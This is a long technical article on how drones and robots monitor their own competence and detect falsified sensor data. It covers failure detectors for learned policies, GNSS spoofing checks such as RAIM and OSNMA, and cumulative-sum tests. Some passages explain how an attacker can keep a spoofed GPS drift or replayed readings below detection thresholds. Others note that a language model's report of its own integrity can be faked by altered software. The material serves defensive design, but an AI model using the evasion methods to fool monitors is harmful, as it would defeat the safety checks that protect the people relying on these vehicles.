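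Taking the highest score from each flight makes the 10% false-alarm rate apply to the whole flight. A 10% rate for single readings would allow 2,700 false alarms over the 27,000 position updates left in the drone's flight. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies the per-run rule to a two-armed robot, after smoothing the scores so that brief spikes count for less. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the single threshold simple but conservative, and obtains tighter limits by letting the threshold change during a run.

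Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% takes at least 99 normal flights, and 0.1% takes at least 999. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the sets of flights that engineers might have recorded. With 19 flights, there is about a one in twelve chance that the resulting threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 20%.

The guarantee also does not cover missed failures, because the threshold comes from normal runs alone. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the 10% false-alarm target but catch only about 10% of failures.

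The most serious limitation is the assumption of exchangeability, which means that the recorded flights and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. A new season breaks this assumption. If eight of the 19 summer flights scored above 4.8 and snow adds 2 points to every score, 42% of such flights would exceed the threshold of 6.8 and cause false alarms, even though the drone was flying as well as before. According to the study of the two-armed robot, the causes of such shifts include changes in the environment, worn hardware and sensor drift. The study suggests recalibrating systems that stay in service for a long time. A drone out of radio contact can recalibrate only if its software can judge which of its recent flights were normal.

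### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

A monitor that detected every unfamiliar image would still be poor at detecting errors. The drone's network might handle snow-covered gravel correctly although its training images contained no snow, and might miss a grey cable on grey soil in familiar summer conditions. Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs that a network handles correctly its model scope, and argue that engineers should judge monitors by whether they catch inputs outside that scope. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, even though the same inputs are novel to both.

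They tested the difference on standard sets of small pictures, not on a vehicle. Because they knew which pictures were new, they could simulate a flawless novelty detector and count the errors it would miss. When the new pictures showed kinds of object missing from the training data, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments, because the network had made those errors on familiar pictures. The result was worse for pictures with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and for adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to make the network fail.

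For example, one of their networks classified 93.7% of the original pictures correctly, but 80.4% after the researchers doubled their brightness. Given 1,000 pictures of each kind, a detector that flags every brightened picture and nothing else would stop 196 errors, but it would also stop 804 correct answers and miss 63 errors on the originals. It would catch 76% of all errors, and about four in five of its alarms would be false.

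A drone therefore needs to check its operating conditions, its input and what the network does with that input. Dario and colleagues run these checks in series. The first uses the aircraft's position and attitude, the second uses the image, and the third uses the features the network computes from the image. To test the second and third, they added blur, fog and noise to images but left the position data unchanged, so the first check could not detect the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a stricter version of the third check. Engineers first identify the features that the network relies on to estimate the aircraft's position, and the software discards any estimate made without them. This is meant to catch an image that looks valid but produces a confident answer for the wrong reasons.

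### DARPA's competency programme

The largest effort to build such checks into a complete system was probably Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme manager gave the example of choosing between two driverless cars on a rainy night. One reports that it can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times in those conditions. The other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

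DARPA awarded four contracts worth $20.9 million in total for its CAML programme, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations, and its *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete.

One of the contractors, BAE Systems, developed software called MindfuL. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* says the software sorts sensor data into topics such as "dark" or "rain" and records how well the machine-learning system performed under each. It then uses relative entropy to measure how far the present mix of topics differs from past experience, and issues an alert if the difference is significant. The standard formula is Σ p × ln(p/q), where p is a topic's share of the current scene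 and q is its share of the record. If the record is 10% dark and the present scene is 90% dark, the result is 1.76, while identical mixes give 0. A BAE scientist suggested also using the software to find degraded sensors, because bad data look unfamiliar too. That would be useful, but the alert alone would not show whether the cause was a fault, such as a dirty lens, or a real change in conditions, such as dusk.

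*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports BAE's results for a simulated car whose network estimated the distance to obstacles. The work used 80,000 simulated images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night. The system predicted how well the network would perform and which strategy it would use, where a strategy is a group of similar internal activation patterns. DARPA had asked contractors for four measures, which Israelsen and colleagues phrase as questions.

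| Measure | Question | BAE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment include every influence on competence? | More than 95% |
| Correctness | Is the effect of each influence known? | 90% when predicting a single strategy, 100% when predicting the mix of strategies |
| Fidelity | Does the system predict competence accurately? | 80% with a few broad combinations of conditions, 99% with the full detail |
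| Reliability | Does the system keep to its stated competence? | No figure |

These are a contractor's own results from a simulator, and the two-page summary doesn't explain how the fidelity percentages follow from the underlying scores. Planer and Sierchio explain how the system would suggest an alternative action when the network is likely to miss an obstacle, but they don't report how often this kept the car safe, which is the reliability figure that matters most for an unmanned system.

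A project with real robots provides better evidence on that point. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) used a wheeled robot that judged distance with two cameras, a method that fails on blank walls and reflective surfaces. They trained one network to mark the parts of an image where the distance estimate would probably be wrong, using a depth camera to supply the correct distances. A second stage learned to predict from those parts whether the robot was about to fail. Splitting the job this way reduced the number of costly failures needed for training. The DARPA contract that funded this work also funded Charles River Analytics' CAML project, which the company describes in *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths*.

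The planner stores a failure probability for each segment of its map and chooses routes that balance this risk against travel time. When the robot passes a segment again, the planner updates the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by adding the log odds of the new prediction and subtracting those of the starting estimate. With a starting estimate of 5%, one prediction of 70% raises the segment's failure probability to 70%, and a second raises it to 99%. This update treats the two predictions as independent evidence. If the same odd reflection caused the network to make the same error both times, 99% is far too high, and the robot will avoid a usable route.

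Rabiee and colleagues compared their planner with one that only counted past failures on each segment, in places where neither had been before.

| Trial | Tasks | Completed with failure prediction | Completed by counting past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot in a maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot on one floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated car in a city | 100 | 97% | 83% |

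The counting planner had to fail at a place before it could avoid it, and a drone may not survive its first failure. The trials on real robots were small, though. Even a planner that fails 9% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing all 31 tasks. In simulation, the system correctly predicted a little over 70% of failures. Most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from the training examples, so a network that predicts failures can also be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

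### Detecting failures of learned robot policies

In the systems described so far, networks only interpreted images, and ordinary software chose the actions. In many newer robots, a single network, called a policy, does both. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and outputs movements. Almost all the tests below used robot arms at tables, or simulations of them, not vehicles.

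*SAFE* (2025) found that the internal features of vision-language-action models (VLAs) contain signs of success and failure that are similar across tasks. It trains a small detector on features from successful and failed runs to output a single score for the likelihood of failure. Collecting failed runs is expensive, and for a vehicle it involves crashes.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks that don't require failed runs. The first is the Mahalanobis distance, computed on the features just before the network's output. The second measures whether the policy keeps to its plan. A VLA typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the old and new plans overlap. The software averages the difference between them over the overlap and divides it by the speed of movement, because an error of a centimetre matters more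 when the arm is moving slowly. This second check works like an ensemble whose members are the same network at successive moments, and it needs very little computation.

Plans can also change for good reasons, so each new consistency score combines 90% of the old score with 10% of the latest measurement. After a sudden and lasting change, the score takes seven planning steps to move halfway to its new level, while the feature distance has no such delay.

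On six tasks with real robot arms, with roughly 80 runs per policy, neither check was best on every task. Detectors were scored on a scale where 1 means that they separate all failures from successes. When one VLA arranged blocks, consistency scored 0.92 and feature distance 0.83. When the same VLA opened drawers, consistency scored 0.83 and feature distance 0.90. The combination of the two scored between 0.63 and 1.00 on different tasks, so a designer can't assume that a result from one task will hold for another. Some competing methods, which draw 32 sample plans at every step and measure their spread, did as well or better on particular tasks but were too slow to run in real time.

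In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned to training on failures but used only the part of each failed run before the failure began. They reasoned that a detector trained on later moments would learn to recognize a dropped cup rather than the signs that a cup is about to be dropped. Their training and test data came from 3,180 runs. A commercial AI model watched the videos and marked when each failure began, which cost about a cent per failed run, but the accuracy of these marks limits the accuracy of the results.

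They scored detectors by the share of failures caught by the time the failure began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged random runs at their start would score 20%.

| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Simulation, new skills | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podolinsky and colleagues | 67.9 | 40.2 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 |
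| *SAFE*, recurrent version | 64.6 | 40.4 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6 | 30.6 | 15.9 | 43.0 | 19.6 |

The training method helped most when the robot needed a skill missing from the training data, such as pushing a button. But every detector did much worse on new tasks, and on the real robot even the best was only slightly better than random flagging. Of the three detectors, the Mahalanobis distance did best on familiar tasks in simulation and worst on new ones, probably because it treats every new task as a deviation, whether or not the robot can do it.

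Podolinsky and colleagues also replaced ordinary conformal prediction with a method that accounts for missed failures as well as false alarms. It tests possible thresholds on recorded successes and failures, and keeps those that meet both a false-alarm target and an early-detection target with 90% confidence. If no threshold qualifies, it returns none, and a designer would learn before deployment that the detector isn't good enough. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 trials, depending on the targets. In the remaining trials, both targets were always met on familiar tasks. On new tasks, where exchangeability fails, the false-alarm target was met in 40% to 86% of these trials. Ordinary conformal thresholds met it in at most 21%.

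Knowing both rates lets a designer calculate how much an alarm means. If a fraction π of runs fail, at least a fraction β of failures set off the alarm, and at most a fraction α of successes do, then Bayes' rule gives:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

In these trials, the guaranteed minimum share of alarms that were correct ranged from 58% to 71%, which was possible only because the robots failed often. If the survey drone fails on 5% of flights, and its detector catches 60% of failures with a 20% false-alarm rate, that minimum is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19), or 14%. Six out of seven alarms could be false, and a drone that abandoned its survey at every alarm would lose about a fifth of the flights that would have succeeded.

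The detector at least needs little computation, taking about 0.9 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, while the policy in the main simulation planned every 400 milliseconds. Comparing each image with every stored training example took 369 milliseconds and about 3 gigabytes of memory. The detector also predicts the likely type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help software choose a response. On new tasks with the real robot, however, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate than always choosing the most common type.

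### Language models as planners

Some robots use a large language model to turn a request into a program that calls the robot's functions. The model can write a plausible program for two arms when the robot has only one. Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026), in *iAm.md*, tried to prevent this by giving the model a text file that describes the robot's structure, sensors and functions, and lists what remains unknown. The file states that a success signal from the gripper means only that the fingers moved as commanded. It lists whether the robot is holding anything as unknown, because the robot has no sensor for that. The model has to compare each request with the file and with the functions actually running, and report the task as blocked if something is missing.

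In the experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, had to write a program that made a simulated robot with an arm and wheels pick up a drink can and place it on a sofa. With the file, the model had a working program after 50 minutes, and 4 of its 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without the file, it ran out of time at 110 minutes after 19 failed grasps, having spent part of that time learning by trial and error how the gripper worked and how far the arm could reach. The model then adapted the first program to move a cube across a table, which took another 94 minutes.

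This shows that a written self-description can reduce a model's work, at least in a single run per condition. Because the robot could do both tasks, the result doesn't show that the model can identify a task beyond the robot's ability. Testing that would require mixing possible and impossible requests and counting how often the model accepts the impossible ones and declines the possible ones. For the drone, the file could record that no sensor detects ice on the propellers. A model that reads this should treat "return safely through cloud" as uncertain, even after the motors have accepted the command.

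A language model can also output a percentage for its chance of success, or a statement that its processing seems normal. Both come from the network they describe. The percentage needs a calibration test on the robot and in the conditions where it will be used. The statement is even weaker evidence, because altered software can still output that it is intact. The check on the model file therefore has to run outside the model.

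## Detecting failed or falsified sensor readings

Every estimate of competence depends on sensor readings, and a small drone may have only one source for its position. In *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) found that most small drones navigate only by GPS, the US satellite-navigation system, even when they return home automatically. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, which makes them easy to imitate.

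A sensor that stops reporting is easy to notice, but plausible wrong values are harder to catch because software can only check them against something else, such as another sensor, a prediction or a cryptographic proof of origin.

### Comparing satellites with one another

A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts that time into a distance. Its cheap clock adds the same unknown error to every distance, so the receiver has to solve for four unknowns (three position coordinates and the clock error), which takes four satellites.

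Measured distances to four satellites almost always fit some position, even if one of them is wrong. Adding a fifth satellite lets a receiver detect an error, because five distances fit a single position only if they agree. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a standard function of aviation receivers, uses this extra measurement. The receiver calculates the best-fitting position, squares the difference between each measured distance and the distance calculated from that position, divides each square by its expected size, and adds up the results. A large total means that at least one measured distance is wrong.

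A satellite navigation receiver needs at least six satellites in view to identify a faulty one. Suppose a clock error makes the measured distance to one satellite 60 metres too long. With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each in turn and test whether the other five agree, which they will do only when the faulty one is left out. With five, leaving one out leaves four, and any four will fit some position, so the receiver can raise an alarm but can't correct its position. A barometric altimeter can replace one satellite because it measures height independently, and most drones carry one.

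RAIM also calculates how large an undetected position error could be, given the satellites' arrangement. Aircraft receivers compare this figure with a limit that depends on the phase of flight. On final approach, the limit is 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres). A drone photographing strips of land 30 metres wide would need a far tighter limit, which the satellites in view may not support.

A more serious weakness is that RAIM only tests whether the signals agree. Suppose the transmitter on the hill imitates all seven satellites in view, with the timing that a receiver 200 metres east of the drone would measure. All seven distances then fit a position 200 metres to the east, and the total is as small as on a normal flight. Leaving out satellites doesn't help, because every subset gives the same false position.

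### Checking the signal itself

The receiver can look for signs that a signal didn't come from space. Genuine signals are very weak, and a nearby transmitter usually has to overpower them, so a sudden rise in received power is suspicious. So is a jump in the receiver's clock error, which normally changes smoothly. An attacker can avoid both signs by closely matching the genuine signals at first and then slowly shifting the position the receiver calculates.

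The direction of arrival is harder to fake, because genuine signals come from all over the sky while a single transmitter sends all its false ones from one place. But measuring direction takes several antennas, and Sharifi and colleagues note in their review of radio jamming that antenna arrays are often too large and draw too much power for small multirotor drones.

Receivers that use several satellite systems and frequencies are also harder to attack, because the attacker has to imitate or block all of them. But Todd Humphreys said in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) that many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, as do the built-in GPS receivers of every aircraft flying today.

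### Proving where a message came from

Galileo, the European satellite-navigation system, now offers cryptographic proof that its navigation messages are genuine. These messages contain the orbit and clock data that a receiver needs to turn signal times into a position. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) describes the process, which works as follows:

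1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation message.
2. Galileo broadcasts a short tag, calculated from the message and a secret key.
3. It broadcasts the key later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain that starts from a root key signed by Galileo's operators.
4. The receiver uses the key to recalculate the tag from the stored message, and accepts the message if the two tags match.

The delay prevents forgery because the receiver has already stored the tag by the time an attacker learns the key. Guessing a tag is also impractical. The receiver must verify at least 40 bits, so a random guess has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding.

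The receiver also needs a roughly correct clock from another source. Otherwise, an attacker could forge messages with keys that Galileo has already published. A receiver with a well-synchronised clock can calculate a position from newly authenticated data every 30 seconds, while one with a poorer clock can do so every 240 seconds.

OSNMA suits a machine that is out of contact. Only some satellites transmit the tags at any time, but those tags also cover the other satellites' messages. New public keys arrive by satellite. The receiver needs the internet only to download the value that verifies those keys, and the European Union expects that value to typically last more than ten years. The main exception is an emergency alert, after which users must stop using OSNMA and consult the service centre. A drone in flight can stop using OSNMA but cannot consult the centre.

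OSNMA doesn't authenticate the distance measurements. If an attacker receives genuine signals at one place and retransmits them towards the drone, the tags remain valid because the messages are unchanged. But the drone's receiver will calculate the position of the attacker's antenna and treat the extra delay as an error in its own clock. An attacker who can delay each satellite's signal separately has more control over the calculated position, since each microsecond of delay adds 300 metres to the measured distance to that satellite. OSNMA doesn't protect against jamming either, according to GeoConnexion's *New Galileo service adds another layer of protection against GNSS interference*. The European Union restricts OSNMA to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems supplement it.

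Galileo's operators plan to close the gap in distance measurement with other services.

| Galileo service | Authenticates messages | Authenticates distances | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | Yes | No | Operational since 24 July 2025 |
| Signal Authentication Service | Yes | Yes | In testing since December 2025 |
| Open Service Authentication | Yes | Yes | Planned for second-generation satellites |
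| Public Regulated Service | Yes | Yes | For government users only |

The Signal Authentication Service encrypts part of the satellite signal, so an attacker can't generate that part in advance. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025), the encryption should cover all but three Galileo satellites by the end of 2026. Users will download files containing pieces of the encrypted code, but can unlock them only with keys that Galileo broadcasts later. A drone that works out of contact would therefore have to load the files before take-off, and would get its verified distances after a delay. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) adds that OSNMA will eventually cover GPS navigation data as well.

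### How common interference has become

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives the rate at which aircraft lost GPS, based on recorded flight data rather than voluntary reports.

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
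|---|---|
| 2021 (from August) | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate barely rose in 2025, but late reports could still increase that year's figure. The table also counts only lost signals, and IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing. Incident reports suggest that spoofing has grown faster. IATA data in Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* show that jamming incidents rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025 and spoofing incidents by 193%. Greater awareness among crews could account for some of that increase.

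Conflicts can make GNSS interference much worse within days. Windward, a ship-tracking company, counted nearly 1,100 affected ships in the Middle East within 24 hours of the US attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, and more than 1,650 on 7 March. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* describes ships whose reported positions were at airports, far inland or above a nuclear power plant. By 12 April, JMIC (2026), a maritime information centre, was describing interference in the region as sporadic and localised.

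GNSS interference also occurs outside war zones. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant increase in Latin America and the Caribbean since September 2025. In November 2026, aircraft over the Netherlands and the southern North Sea lost GPS for about twenty minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that around fifty aircraft were affected, while Hexbird's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026) reports about eighty. Dutch air traffic control thought jamming was the likely cause.

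These figures come from aircraft and ships, so they don't measure the risk to a small drone near the ground, where hills can block a distant jammer but a cheap one nearby may be enough to disrupt the receiver. They are still a reason for designers to expect interference. IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after exposure. If the drone's receiver took that long, the drone would have to fly the whole half hour home without satellite navigation.

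The drone's software has to find the error from its own data, while pilots can also cross-check their position against radio beacons and ask air traffic control. Even so, *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026), an article for the European aviation regulator's online community, notes that crews may not know at first whether they are dealing with interference or a technical fault. IATA adds that spoofing sometimes sets off no cockpit warning.

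### Comparing a reading with a prediction

The difference between a position reading and the software's prediction is the residual. Its size means little until the software divides it by the spread expected on a normal flight. For a reading on three axes, the test value is:

g = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + (r₃/σ₃)²

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the residuals on the three axes, and σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are their standard deviations. When errors on different axes are correlated, engineers replace this sum with the matrix formula for the Mahalanobis distance.

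The standard deviations have to cover errors in both the reading and the prediction. If the standard deviation is 2 metres for the receiver's error and 1.5 metres for the prediction error, it is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 metres for the residual. For simplicity, this example treats the drone's prediction error as negligible, so σ is 2 metres on each axis. Residuals of 3, −1 and 2 metres then give a g of 2.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.5.

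If the errors are normally distributed and independent between axes, g follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each axis. A threshold of 11.3 then gives false alarms on 1% of normal readings. The drone runs the test five times a second, or 18,000 times an hour, so it would average 180 false alarms an hour.

Designers can raise the threshold to reduce this number. Without noise, a sudden jump along one axis passes the test if it is smaller than σ times the square root of the threshold.

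| False alarms on average | Threshold for g | Largest jump that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 180 an hour | 11.3 | 6.7 metres |
| 18 an hour | 16.3 | 8.1 metres |
| 1 an hour | 22.3 | 9.5 metres |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 36.6 | 12.1 metres |

From the first row to the last, false alarms become 180,000 times rarer, while the largest jump that can go unnoticed less than doubles. A strict threshold is therefore a good tradeoff for sudden errors. Noise makes detection uncertain near the limit, and a jump exactly at the limit triggers the alarm on its first reading about 60% of the time.

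The last row depends heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. It requires a false alarm rate of one in 18 million tests, which is too low to confirm with a few hundred hours of test flights. Reflections from buildings and cliffs produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the real rate will probably be higher.

Independence between successive readings also matters. If one error tends to follow another, the average number of alarms stays the same, but they come in clusters. This makes the common remedy of requiring three alarms in a row less effective. With independent readings and a threshold of 11.3, the probability of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, which means about one run every 56 hours. But if each alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the probability rises to 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, which means 45 runs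 an hour. Engineers should therefore set the threshold using recorded flights with the errors in their original order, not the formula alone.

### Adding up small deviations

A test of single readings discards useful evidence. An offset of 1 metre is invisible in one reading with 2 metres of noise, but not in several hundred that all lean the same way. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

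Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + zₖ − b)

The value zₖ is the latest residual on one axis divided by its standard deviation, and b is an allowance for ordinary noise. On a normal flight, subtracting b keeps returning the sum S to zero. When zₖ averages more than b, S grows, and the software raises an alarm once S exceeds a threshold h. The formula detects errors in only one direction, so a three-axis position needs six sums, two for each axis.

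Suppose the designers want to detect a steady residual of 1 metre, which is 0.5 standard deviations. They would usually set b to half of that, 0.25. With h set to 32, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm per 1,000 hours for the six sums together, if successive errors are independent. The 1-metre residual sets off the alarm after about 125 readings, or 25 seconds. The test of single readings with the same false-alarm rate would probably miss it for the whole flight.

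Most drones can run both tests, since neither needs much computing. The single-reading test detects a large jump immediately, and the cumulative sum detects a smaller error that persists.

### Drift that stays below the threshold

An attacker can defeat the cumulative sum by changing the readings slowly enough. If the transmitter on the hill shifts the drone's position readings 3 centimetres further east at every update, they will be 540 metres off after an hour.

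The residual stays small because the drone's software mixes each reading into its position estimate, and the next prediction starts from that estimate. If the software corrects its estimate by a tenth of each residual, the residual settles at 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3 metres, or 0.15 standard deviations. This is less than b, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero. On average, noise would take about two hours to push the sum over the threshold, and the drone has only 90 minutes of flight left. If the software also estimates the drone's speed from these readings, even the 0.3-metre residual can disappear, because the software treats the drift as part of the drone's motion.

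Designers could tune the sum for this particular drift. Setting b to 0.075 and h to 92 would raise the alarm after about four minutes, when the readings were 35 metres off, without changing the calculated false-alarm rate. In practice, satellite position errors wander over several minutes as atmospheric conditions change, which would cause false alarms in such a sensitive test. An attacker could also slow the drift to 1 centimetre per update, which would usually escape the new test but still add up to 180 metres in an hour.

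Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, tried to detect slow changes by checking how a drone moves. At each step, their monitor uses a simplified model of a four-rotor drone to predict the next state from the current state and motor commands. It averages the recent gaps between predicted and reported states, and raises an alarm when the average is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its normal level. The monitor runs outside the autopilot software and needs only the data the autopilot already transmits.

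They tested it in a simulator with PX4, a widely used autopilot program. When they slowly increased an error in the accelerometer and gyroscope readings, the monitor raised an alarm after about 12 seconds, compared with about 40 seconds for an ordinary residual test. When they added irregular delays to the control loop, the monitor raised an alarm after about 8 seconds.

Part of this lead may come from a more sensitive threshold. If the averages are normally distributed, 0.6% of them exceed the threshold on an ordinary flight, or about 1,100 an hour at 50 updates a second. These would cluster because consecutive averages share most of their data. Ganiuly and colleagues report that the measure stayed stable during normal and aggressive simulated flights, but a long real flight with gusts and vibration would be a harder test. Their simulated attacks also followed a fixed pattern, while a real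 attacker could adjust the drift to stay below the threshold.

A stronger remedy is to compare the change in satellite position with the distance flown as measured by the ground-tracking camera. But if the camera's speed estimate can be off by up to 1% and the drone flies at 10 metres per second, the software has to accept a disagreement of up to 0.1 metres per second. A false drift at that rate would go undetected and add up to 360 metres in an hour. The 3-centimetre drift is faster, at 0.15 metres per second, so the drone could detect it after averaging enough readings to reduce the noise.

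Designers can use this method to calculate the largest position error that an attacker could build up unnoticed by the end of a flight, and check whether the drone could tolerate it. If not, the drone needs to re-establish its position from time to time, for example by matching a road junction or river bend to a stored map. Neither the speed check nor the map will help much over snow or featureless sand.

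### Replayed readings

An attacker who controls a sensor's data connection can record normal readings and play them back later. This works best against machines that do the same thing all day, such as an unattended pumping station. Yesterday's flow readings contain real sensor noise and match today's predictions if the pump has the same setting, so the residual test and the cumulative sum will both pass them even if the pump is running dry.

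Engineers can detect replayed sensor readings by adding a small random signal to the commands, a technique called physical watermarking. For example, the control software might vary a pump's setting slightly every minute and keep the pattern secret. Flow readings replayed from yesterday would then be detectable because they would follow yesterday's pattern instead of today's.

Suppose the flow sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 2 litres per minute and the random variation has a standard deviation of 1. On a normal day, the software's prediction includes the random variation, so the residual has a variance of 2² = 4. During a replay, the reading contains yesterday's variation and the prediction contains today's, so the variance rises to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the station takes one reading a minute and accepts a 0.1% false-alarm rate per test, it needs about 360 readings, or six hours, to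 detect 99% of replays from this change in variance. Doubling the random variation raises the variance during a replay to 12 and cuts the time to about 50 minutes, but it also makes the pump run less steadily on every normal day.

A drone could do something similar by making small random turns and checking whether its satellite-derived position follows them. A recording made earlier or elsewhere would not contain the turns. But a transmitter that tracks the drone and adds a small offset to its true position would reproduce them, so the method wouldn't detect the slow drift. It also fails at the pumping station if the attacker can read the commands and use them to add the right variation to the replayed readings.

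### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

Adding sensors reliably corrects false readings only if most of the sensors are accurate. If three altimeters read 120, 121 and 260 metres, the software can take the middle value and ignore the third altimeter. But if an attacker makes two of them read 260, the middle value is false. If four altimeters split two against two, the software can detect the disagreement but can't tell which pair is correct.

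If measurements are free of noise, a system can always detect errors in q sensors only if the remaining sensors still determine the answer after any q are removed. It can always correct those errors only if the remaining sensors still determine the answer after any 2q are removed. The number doubles because the same readings can be explained by errors in one group of q sensors or in a different group of q. Only the sensors outside both groups can distinguish these explanations. If their readings fit both, no software can tell from the readings alone which group is corrupted.

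When sensors all measure the same quantity, the system can recover the true value only if fewer than half are corrupted. Satellite navigation needs four satellites to remain after one is removed to detect a single bad satellite, or after two are removed to correct for it. Detection therefore takes five satellites and correction takes six, the same numbers that RAIM (receiver autonomous integrity monitoring) needs. Correcting for two bad satellites takes eight, since four must be removed.

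The count has to reflect how many sources a single attack can affect. Twelve satellites count as twelve sources when one satellite fails, but a single transmitter can imitate all twelve, so the drone's satellite receiver counts as only one sensor against spoofing. The drone also needs a separate count for each quantity it measures, because a sensor that helps check one may not help with another. Its barometer, for example, helps check height but can't detect a sideways shift. If only the receiver and the camera measure sideways movement, the drone can detect that they disagree but can't determine which is wrong.

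Noise weakens the rule further because the software has to tolerate small differences between readings. An attacker who stays within that tolerance can corrupt a reading even if most sensors are uncompromised, although the error is usually small unless it builds up over time.

### The cost of rejecting a correct reading

A large residual means that a reading and a prediction disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. Always assuming that the sensor is wrong is risky. ispace's lunar lander Hakuto-R crashed in April 2023 after its software rejected correct altitude readings.

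ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) reconstructs the descent from flight data. The lander started from an altitude of about 100 km. After a filter for implausible readings had cut off the sensor's data at the crater rim, the lander still slowed to less than 1 metre per second as planned, but its software put the altitude at zero when it was actually about 5 km. It continued to sink slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell to the surface.

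The sensor was a laser rangefinder, according to SpaceNews. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reports that it and the rest of the hardware worked properly. A better sensor would therefore have made no difference. ispace identified a decision to change the landing site as a major contributing factor in the crash. The company made the change after its critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations didn't adequately include the terrain along the new route.

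The expected spread in the residual test was too small to cover a 3 km change in ground height. Including a terrain map in the prediction would have reduced the residual. Designers should recalculate the expected spread whenever the route changes.

The filter's error also persisted because later readings kept differing from the uncorrected estimate and were rejected. One way to avoid this is to compare rejected readings with one another. A broken sensor often produces erratic or frozen values, while a working one produces values that change at the rate expected from the vehicle's speed. Another way is to look for physical contradictions, such as an estimated altitude of zero with no sign of contact with the ground. Either check could have provided evidence that the estimate was wrong.

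Engineers can also let the expected spread grow while the software ignores a sensor, so that the software eventually accepts the readings again. This would help a lander whose estimate is wrong, but it can also help an attacker. Suppose the drone rejects its satellite readings for ten minutes and navigates by camera, and the standard deviation of its position error on each axis grows to 60 metres. With a threshold of 36.6, the test will then accept a reading up to 6.05 × 60 = 363 metres away. If an attacker has kept transmitting a false position 300 metres to the east, the test will now accept it.

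Good spoofing can produce readings that are consistent with one another, so consistency alone doesn't show that they are genuine. The drone should accept the satellite position again only when it agrees with a source that a spoofing transmitter can't also influence, such as a landmark. Until then, its software should keep both possible positions, and the drone should reserve enough energy to fly home from either.

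## Detecting tampering with hardware, software and stored models

Every sensor check runs as software on the drone's computer, so an attacker who can replace that software can remove the checks. The drone therefore also needs checks on the computer itself, starting when somebody connects the battery.

### Self-test at power-on

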